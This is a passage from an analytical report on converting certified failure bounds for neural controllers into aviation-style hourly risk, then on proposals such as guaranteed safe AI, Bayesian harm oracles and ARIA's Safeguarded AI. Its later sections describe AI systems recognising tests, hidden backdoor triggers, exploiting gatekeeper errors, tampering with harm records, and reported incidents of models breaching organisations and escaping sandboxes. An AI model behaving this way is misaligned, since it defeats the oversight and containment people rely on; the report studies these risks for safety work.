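Besides setting a numerical target, the FAA tells designers to assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however unlikely that failure is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. Even a certified bound of 10⁻¹² would therefore not justify giving one network sole control of a function whose failure would destroy the aircraft.

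A backup can help with both requirements. In an example from the FAA, one of two systems has already failed unnoticed with probability 1/1,000. The other can then be allowed to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, and a gust outside the noise model might cause a neural controller and its backup to fail together.

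### Software and learned components

Software fails when an input triggers a design error, not through wear, and engineers have no accepted way to assign a rate to errors they haven't found. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts development assurance instead. The developer follows a documented process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying the design against them, and the process is stricter where failures would be more severe. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore applies to a failure condition to which software may contribute, but the software itself must meet a required level of rigour rather than a failure rate.

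IEC 61508 similarly sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but prescribes development techniques for software. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest.

A certified failure probability doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it is a numerical claim about a design. The FAA generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and it asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data and methods. It also considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to quantify at present. The collision-avoidance bound of Katz and colleagues depends on such a probability, the 20% chance that a pilot accelerates the wrong way after an alert.

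Learned components are even harder to assure. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that the system's performance depends heavily on its training data. EASA insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

The European rules for such systems are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described them as the first of two stages, with three months for public comment. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* states that the rulemaking builds on guidance for machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them.

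EASA's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers in the earlier cases, until a later draft (EASA, 2026). That draft, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, also covers automated operations with no person present. In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence about data, robustness and performance within a declared operating domain, but gives no permitted failure rate for a network.

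### From episodes to hours

Suppose a certificate proves that a controller fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶ in a 100-second episode. An hour of continuous operation contains 36 episodes, so by the union bound the failure probability per hour is at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 36,000 times the aviation limit. Meeting the limit would require a bound of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per episode, or an independent backup that fails in at most one of every 36,000 controller failures.

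The conversion depends on how often the task occurs. If the controller is active only for a 100-second landing at the end of a two-hour flight, the same bound gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. In either case, every episode has to begin inside the certificate's starting set. The 99.9999% success probabilities from logarithmic certificates are likewise per run, so converting them to hourly risk requires the number of runs per hour.

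The earlier exponential barrier for the one-dimensional loop gives a bound close to the aviation limit. It limits the growth in failure probability to 5.44 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at ten steps per second, which is within the FAA's factor of three. Raising the constant in the barrier from 30 to 35 lowers the hourly figure to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. However, this is a toy loop, and the bound requires the noise to be exactly Gaussian.

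### From encounters to flight hours

The bound of 0.0605 for collision avoidance is a probability per encounter, so converting it to an hourly rate requires an encounter rate. If there are λ encounters per flight hour on average, the rate of near mid-air collisions is at most 0.0605λ per flight hour. An encounter here means that another aircraft comes within 500 ft horizontally while its altitude is within the model's range.

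If encounters occurred once in 1,000 flight hours, for example, the bound would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵ near collisions per flight hour. It would fall to 10⁻⁹ only if encounters occurred no more than once in 60 million flight hours.

This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every encounter as if it began in the worst possible state. Most aircraft that pass over one another are well separated in altitude, and near collisions often do not result in a collision. A realistic estimate would weight the bound for each starting state by how often that state occurs in recorded traffic.

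The collision-avoidance system doesn't cause most of these encounters, so the collision risk with it should also be compared with the risk without it. The aircraft model of Katz and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the latter if the two aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude and the pilot never receives an alert. Each second, the random accelerations of the two aircraft have a combined variance of 86.8 ft²/s⁴. An acceleration with k seconds left changes the final altitude difference by k − 0.5 times its size, and the squares of these factors add up to 21,330 over 40 seconds. The standard deviation of the final difference is therefore √(86.8 × 21,330), or about 1,360 ft. If we ignore the limits on vertical speed, the probability that the aircraft end up within 100 ft of each other vertically is about 0.059.

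The certified bound of 0.0605 is slightly higher than the worst-case risk without the network, so on its own it does not prove that the network reduces that risk. For level starts the bound is 0.0473, which proves a reduction of a little under a fifth. In this model, the aircraft's random movement is large enough that they usually miss each other without any advice. A 6% bound is therefore not impressive here, as it would be if nearly every unassisted encounter ended in a collision.

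### What testing can reach

By the 3/n rule, n failure-free hours show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per hour is below about 3/n. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft and 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 flying continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network restarts the count unless there is a separate argument that the old results still apply.

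Butler and Finelli made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that running several independently written versions of the software does not avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all failure rates are equally plausible initially and the system runs for T hours without failing, it survives another t hours with probability T/(T + t). For example, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000.

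Simulation is much faster than physical testing. If 10,000 processor cores each simulate a simple plant 1,000 times faster than real time, they complete three billion simulated hours in 300 hours. For a small model, sampling can therefore test for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, but the result applies only to the simulated plant and noise.

### Statistical verification of neural controllers

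Statistical verification samples complete runs of the closed loop and gives a bound with a stated confidence. The number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so it can handle systems far too large for a grid.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents a method that trains a controller on a small set of starting states, tests it on random starts and disturbances, and adds any failures to the training cases. Once a controller passes, the method enlarges the set of starting states and repeats the process. The paper applies this method to a cart-pole and to a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

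A pass means that, with 99% confidence, the probability of breaking a safety limit or falling short of a performance threshold is at most 1% per run. In a test of fixed size, this takes 459 runs without a failure. If each run lasted 20 seconds, as the cart-pole's hardware runs did, a 1% failure probability would mean an average of 1.8 failures per hour of continuous operation.

The 99% also applies to only one test of one controller. If the procedure tested 20 controllers that all fell slightly short of the safety target, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 18%. Each round of retraining and retesting therefore weakens the evidence from the final pass.

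Compared with the regions that could be proved safe for a conventional controller on a linear model, the verified starting regions were 6 times as large for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning all failed the same tests. Their estimated violation probabilities on the smaller regions ranged from 2.6% to 13.7% for the cart-pole and from 5.3% to 47.6% for the quadrotor.

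On real hardware, the version trained with noise brought the cart to rest within 1.7 seconds from all three starting positions, with or without a large fan blowing. The conventional controller usually took close to the full 20 seconds, and it failed to fly the quadrotor course with the fan on. Only the conventional controller had a mathematical proof, which covered a linear model with no wind.

Curcio and colleagues also tried controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the test on the smaller region. The cart-pole controller trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. Neither quadrotor controller completed the course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The manoeuvres may have taken the quadrotors outside their verified regions, or the change of simulator alone may have caused the failures. The hardware evidence for the final controllers is also limited.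 If each of the six cart-pole settings was run once, six successes show only that the failure probability is below 39%, with 95% confidence.

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measured how badly a run goes, not just whether it fails. They trained six controllers to steer a small racing car through a hallway using distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). For each run they recorded the closest approach to a wall, and they bounded the severity that 90% of runs do not exceed. A negative bound means those runs keep the required distance.

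They simulated 50,000 runs for each controller with each of three sensor models. The first adds simple noise to perfect readings, the second drops five of the 21 laser rays, and the third is a neural network trained on real scanner data. The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence.

| Controller | Simple noise | Dropped rays | Learned from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
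| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |

Under simple noise, all six controllers pass, which proves a failure probability of at most 10%. Under the other two sensor models, all six fail, and at least 8% of the sampled runs come too close to a wall. The 50,000 runs made the statistical error very small, but they could not show that the sensor model was wrong. The study did not test the controllers' safety on a physical car.

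### Doubt about the model

A certified bound ε holds only if the model is right. Let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and let q be the failure probability in that case. Then

P(failure) ≤ ε + δq

Reducing ε does not change the second term, so the overall claim can never be much stronger than δq. The value of δ measures an engineer's belief rather than the frequency of an event, so two engineers may reasonably disagree about it.

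In the one-dimensional loop, the exponential barrier gives a bound of ε = 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ on the failure probability over ten steps. If the noise is instead Student-t with the same variance, the loop fails with probability 0.004. If an engineer gives this alternative a 1% chance, the overall failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, some 60 million times the certified bound, and a better barrier would not noticeably change it.

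The effect is even stronger over longer periods. With Student-t noise and ten steps per second, the loop would fail about 15 times in an hour. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the first hour, the engineer would have to be sure that the chance of the Gaussian model being wrong is at most about one in a billion.

But an hour of testing would almost certainly expose such a bad alternative, so it is easy to rule out. An alternative with a very small q adds little to the total risk. The troublesome alternatives have an intermediate q, with failures rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to matter in service.

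We can put a number on this. Suppose the system has run for n independent hours without failure, under the same conditions as in service. An alternative with hourly failure probability q had a chance of (1 − q)ⁿ of surviving the test. Its contribution to the risk in the next hour is therefore at most about δq(1 − q)ⁿ/(1 − δ). This is largest when q is about 1/n, which gives

P(failure in the next hour) ≤ ε + 0.37δ/((1 − δ)n)

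provided that nε is small. The result also holds if the doubt is spread over many alternatives. With δ = 1% and 1,000 good hours, the second term is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Bringing it down to 10⁻⁹ takes 3.7 million hours.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, in which all failure rates are equally plausible, the probability of failure in the next hour falls to 10⁻⁹ only after a billion failure-free hours. If the engineer trusts the certificate at 99%, the required testing falls by a factor of about 270, to about 3.7 million hours, which is still far more than a test programme can provide. The 99% is hard to justify, because another proof under the same model does not increase it.

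### Ranking designs and finding faults

Defenders of certificates can reply that a bound is useful for comparing controllers even if nobody believes its absolute value. When two controllers are analysed under the same model, most of the model's errors affect both bounds, so the comparison may be more reliable than either bound alone.

The evidence that a ranking of controllers carries over from a simple model to a more realistic one is mixed. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four controllers to guide an underwater vehicle along a pipeline, then ranked them with 5,000 runs of a simple model and again with 300 runs of a detailed physics simulator. The order was the same except that the best two, which were nearly equal, changed places. In their car experiment, the ranking did not carry over. Controller 1 was the best under simple noise and the worst with the sensor model learned from real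 data, while controller 6 went from second worst to best.

A theorem in the same study guarantees that two controllers keep their ranking in reality if their risks in the model differ by at least 2Δ, where Δ is a bound on how much corresponding runs in the model and in reality can differ. This holds because the distance to danger changes by at most Δ for each controller. For the car, Δ between the second and third sensor models was between 2.6 and 2.9, but the controllers' risks under the second model differed by less than 0.14, so the theorem could not guarantee any of the rankings.

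Ranking controllers by certified bounds has a further weakness, because a lower upper bound need not mean a lower true risk. For example, the barriers for the one-dimensional loop gave very different bounds for the same controller. A designer comparing two controllers should at least use the same method, grid and computing time for both, but even then one may get a lower bound only because it is easier to certify.

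The case for using proof attempts to find faults is stronger. When one turns up a state from which the system fails, an engineer can replay that state in a better simulator or on a test bench and see the problem without knowing a failure rate. Julian and Kochenderfer found their collision-avoidance network's repeated reversals this way. Finding faults also fits the FAA's approach to software, in which the purpose of verification is to find and remove design errors.

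## Proposals to give general AI systems a proved bound on the probability of harm

The proofs so far cover controllers with a few state variables and one fixed task. Some researchers want the same kind of guarantee for general AI systems, which write software, answer questions and carry out plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework for this. One of its 17 authors, Alessandro Abate, also co-wrote the 2008 paper that is the source of the first section's recursion for the probability of staying safe.

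Some proponents argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in systems that could do serious damage. They compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Its result may be a proof, a bound on the failure probability, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

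Each part has a counterpart in a control loop.

| Guaranteed Safe AI | Control loop | Collision-avoidance case |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Policy | Nine advisory networks |
| World model | Plant equation and noise distribution | Random accelerations of both aircraft |
| Safety specification | Unsafe set, horizon and permitted failure probability | No near mid-air collision at the end of 40 seconds |
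| Verifier | Certificate or abstraction, and the program that checks it | Network verifier and value iteration |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, by how much safety each would give. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the failure probability, and a level 10 verifier also gives a proof short enough for people to read. By these definitions, the collision-avoidance bound has a level 9 verifier. Its specification is only at level 3, because experts wrote the specification by hand for one narrow property. Its world model is also at about level 3, because experts can audit it but nobody derived the pilots' errors from physics.

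AI progress helps the verifier most directly. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so the program that searches for it need not be trustworthy. Neural certificate methods already separate the search from the check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world and has no means of acting on it.

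### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a specification before releasing it. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

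The plan then changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because he expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. The £18 million reserved for that work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

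The second change was to the applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which it now considers false. The revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

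By late 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. One earlier team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on supermartingale certificates led by Mirco Giacobbe, who co-wrote the continuous-time certificates described earlier. The thesis includes reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that the new tools should handle. The programme ends in 2027.

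None of these results bounds the harm a general AI system might do. The programme now concentrates on proving properties of what an AI produces, such as a program. A proof about a program is equally valid whether a person or an untrustworthy AI wrote the program. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

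### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

A world model for a general AI system would have to come largely from data, and several models may fit the data equally well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to bound the probability of harm without knowing which model is right. A system starts with a prior probability for each candidate model, which they call a theory, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high.

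Suppose three theories remain, with posterior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability that some action causes harm is 0 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.9 under the third. The weighted average is 0.093, so a rule that blocks actions with an average above 0.1 would allow this one, even though it has a 0.9 probability of causing harm if the third theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate among the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 excludes the third theory and lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.01.

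By their theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. This holds even if the data depend on earlier actions and the data distribution changes over time.

The proof uses the maximal inequality that also underlies barrier certificates. Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Each new observation multiplies W by m/p, where p is the observation's probability under the true theory and m is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. The expected value of this factor under the true theory is the sum of m over the observations possible under that theory, which is at most 1. W is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, and the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So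 with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory always stays above δ times its prior, and so above α, which keeps it among the plausible theories.

A barrier certificate averages over noise in one known model, whereas δ here limits the chance that the data will mislead the system about which model is true. The plausible theories act as an ambiguity set that the system learns as it runs. If the system blocks every action whose estimated probability of harm is above C, the probability of harm over N actions is at most δ + NC, provided that each estimate includes delayed harm.

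This rule becomes extremely cautious when the target probability of harm is low. To keep the total below one in a million over 1,000 actions, a designer could set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and C to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A theory with a posterior probability of one in a billion could then block an action.

The theorem assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. Because nobody knows which theory is true, nobody knows that prior or can confirm that a given α is small enough. If the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior may settle on theories that predict ordinary data well but are wrong about rare disasters. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, in which the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability eventually gives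 a safe estimate, but the result does not specify how many observations this takes.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. They simulated 10,000 runs of at most 25 steps for each setting.

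With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, and sometimes had less reward and more explosions.

The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. The α that best balances reward and safety may therefore fall outside the range where the theorem applies. With a risk limit of 10% per action, even a rule given the true list allowed frequent explosions, because the risk accumulates over 25 steps.

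Exact updating was possible here because there were only 1,024 lists. For a realistic world model, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior and search for the most cautious plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Too many states for a grid

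The reach-avoid certificates in the earlier experiments covered at most four state variables. A general AI system has far more possible inputs and outputs. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words.

Both groups partly avoid this problem by checking individual outputs. If the gatekeeper checks one proposed action in one situation, the check doesn't depend on what the AI would do in any other, so the size of the network no longer matters. The world model still has to predict the consequences of the action.

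Also, blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. The slot machine stops when the rule blocks every arm, but a drone in flight has to keep acting. The gatekeeper then needs a backup controller with its own proof, which must hold from the state in which the backup takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose dividing a large proof into smaller ones for separate components. The losses accumulate across components, as with the chained control tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification to prove. For a self-driving car, for instance, a collision is easier to define than correct recognition of every object on the road.

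### Harm that is not a set of states

Every certificate in the earlier cases needed an unsafe set, such as all positions within 100 ft of another aircraft. Many harms can't be defined as a set of states. For example, whether medical advice harmed a patient depends on what would have happened without it, and the patient's final state doesn't show that.

Ammann's thesis includes specifications that compare an outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In a known model, a proof could cover two copies of the model under the same disturbances, one with the AI and one without, which doubles the number of state variables. The unsafe set would contain the pairs of states in which only the copy with the AI has a bad outcome. As with the collision-avoidance bound, a certified risk is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

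For broader ideas of harm, a designer may have to choose a measurable substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that tracks harm well in normal use can fail once a capable system optimises against it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective and so share this difficulty. That is a fair comparison, but it doesn't make a proof about the wrong objective any more useful. They also point to narrower tasks where the specification is manageable, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

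Bengio and colleagues consider a related problem, in which the system learns about harm from records. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show it. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. If α is small enough, both theories probably remain plausible until then. The system can therefore avoid the first act of tampering, as long as tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm.

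### No stable distribution of disturbances

People adapt to AI systems, unlike gusts of wind, which behave the same whichever controller an aircraft has. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety records. They advise designers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

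One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and to require safety in every case. This works only if the list is short enough that some system can meet the requirement. In a worst-case analysis of the aircraft model, by contrast, every controller would count as unsafe.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has probability at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, keeping the risk from model error below 0.1% for one day requires ε to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The formula quantifies how accurate the model must be, but a bound on ε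 is as hard to justify as any other claim about model uncertainty.

Their second reply is that an AI could carry out a dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough for it to work, so good models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, which is harder than finding one that works. Their third reply is that all safety strategies rest on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

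Recent incidents show how such an assumption can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. A proof that the models were harmless in a world containing only practice targets could have been correct and still not have covered these breaches. Repeating the evaluation also does not average out a configuration error as it would random noise, because the error is present in every run until someone fixes it.

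In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from that incident that developers should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models.

Ammann's thesis suggests monitoring whether incoming observations still fit the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a self-driving example in which a backup system takes over when observations no longer fit. The warning has to come early enough for the backup to act, and there may be too little time if an AI model has already reached the internet.

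### Systems that behave differently when tested

A statistical test assumes that the controller behaves in service as it did in the test. A general AI system might recognise a test and behave well only then, in which case even a long series of tests without a failure would be weak evidence about the failure probability in service. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite research showing that someone could hide a harmful response in a model so well that testers could not feasibly find it without knowing the trigger.

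A proof over all inputs avoids this weakness because a verifier's bound on a network's output over a cell holds for every input in that cell, whether or not the network could recognise some of them as tests. The advantage of proof over testing would therefore be greatest for systems that might deceive their testers, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for these systems because their networks and input spaces are too large.

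Because the gatekeeper checks each output the AI proposes in service, it does not have to rely on how the AI behaved in tests. The AI could still look for harmful outputs that the gatekeeper wrongly accepts. With a sound proof relative to the world model, it could exploit only errors in the model and the specification, whereas a learned risk estimate would add its own errors to exploit.

### Safety cases for frontier training

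AI developers currently rely on arguments broader than proofs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. A safety case can include a certified bound as one piece of evidence, along with tests, procedures and reasons to trust the model behind the bound.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but doubts that such arguments can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

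The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures in the guidelines:

- Training should not reward models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and developers should check the training data for such flaws.
- Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring of it.
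- Developers should attack their own sandboxes, using models from the training run, to find gaps.
- Live monitoring should alert a person and pause the run when it detects dangerous behaviour, and records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.

The OpenAI guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company, and none of these measures sets an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a safety case with a quantitative guarantee that regulators could compare with a permitted accident rate.

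By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. It said it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended) to prevent harm during training. It therefore combines several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes without live internet access. Like a neural controller and its backup, these layers may not fail independently, because the same skill might let a model defeat both a sandbox and a monitor.
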